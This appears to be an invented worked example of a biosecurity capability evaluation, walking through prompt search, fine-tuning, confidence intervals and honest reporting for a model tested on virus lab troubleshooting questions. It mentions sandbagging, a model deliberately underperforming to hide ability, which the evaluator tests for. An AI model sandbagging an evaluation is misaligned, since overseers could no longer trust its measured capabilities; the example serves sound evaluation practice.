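In this invented example, a developer has 400 questions about troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses, and a program checks the short answers against a key. Before testing, the developer commits to applying stricter safeguards unless the 95% confidence interval for the strongest setup's accuracy lies entirely below 60%. The evaluator puts 4 questions in the exploratory set, 296 in the tuning set and 100 in the held-out set.

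The evaluator runs GEPA on a helpful-only version of the model, using 196 of the tuning questions for feedback and 100 for validation. The budget is 5,000 rollouts. Validating the starting prompt takes 100 of them. Each accepted revision takes 106 and each rejected one takes 6, so a search that accepts 40 revisions and rejects 110 uses

100 + 40 × 106 + 110 × 6 = 5,000 rollouts.

A bad starting prompt can hold back the whole search, so the evaluator runs three searches from different starting prompts and keeps the prompt with the highest validation score. The three searches cost $600 at 4 cents per rollout. To check for sandbagging, the evaluator also fine-tunes the helpful-only version on correct solutions to the 296 tuning questions and tests it with the winning prompt.

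| Model version | Prompt | Questions | Refused | Correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With safeguards | Default | 100 held-out | 22 | 31% | 22–40% |
| Helpful-only | Default | 100 held-out | 2 | 38% | 28–48% |
| Helpful-only | Best found | 100 validation | 1 | 56% | 46–66% |
| Helpful-only | Best found | 100 held-out | 1 | 49% | 39–59% |
| Helpful-only, fine-tuned | Best found | 100 held-out | 0 | 52% | 42–62% |

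The intervals come from the usual approximation for a share p of n questions,

p ± 1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n ).

The intervals describe how the model would do on similar questions, not just on these 100. In its report AI 800-3, NIST treats performance on the test questions and performance on similar questions as separate quantities. Asking the same 100 questions many times would give a very precise score for those questions, but the evaluator would need to add new questions to greatly narrow the interval for similar questions.

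On the held-out questions, the best prompt raised the helpful-only version's score from 38% to 49%. It corrected 19 wrong answers and made 8 correct ones wrong, for a net gain of 11 points with an interval of about 1 to 21. The search therefore probably helped, but the size of the gain is very uncertain. The 56% from validation should not be reported as the main result, because the winner's curse distorts both the score and its interval.

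Fine-tuning added three points, which could easily be chance, so the evaluator has no clear sign of a hidden ability. A test of this size could still miss a moderate one. The evaluator also reads the fine-tuned model's 48 wrong answers and finds no cut-off replies or formatting mistakes of the kind METR would repair.

The strongest setup scored 52%, below the 60% threshold, but its interval extends to 62%. The model therefore needs the stricter safeguards under the developer's rule.

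Suppose the developer then pays for 400 new questions, and the evaluator tests the same fine-tuned model with the same prompt. The model answers 208 correctly, again 52%, but the interval is now 47% to 57%, which meets the developer's condition for lighter safeguards. The report should include both results, because a developer that kept retesting and published only the last result would eventually pass by luck.

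The evaluator can now report: "After three prompt searches of 5,000 rollouts each and fine-tuning on 296 solutions, the helpful-only model answered 52% of 400 new questions correctly (95% interval: 47% to 57%). We tested no other scaffolds, tools or token limits. We did not attempt jailbreaks, because this version rarely refused."

The evaluator can't claim that the model is unable to reach 60%. The search alone added 11 points, and another gain of that size would put the score past the threshold. METR wants the evaluator to declare that it knows of no easy way to improve performance dramatically and that any safety margin it calculated is sufficient. An evaluator that has never raised the token limit or given the model a search tool can't justify that declaration.

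METR also suggests checking such declarations later by having another team try to beat the score. If that team reached 65% with a tool the first evaluator had left out, the developer would have to add the stricter safeguards to a model that people were already using.
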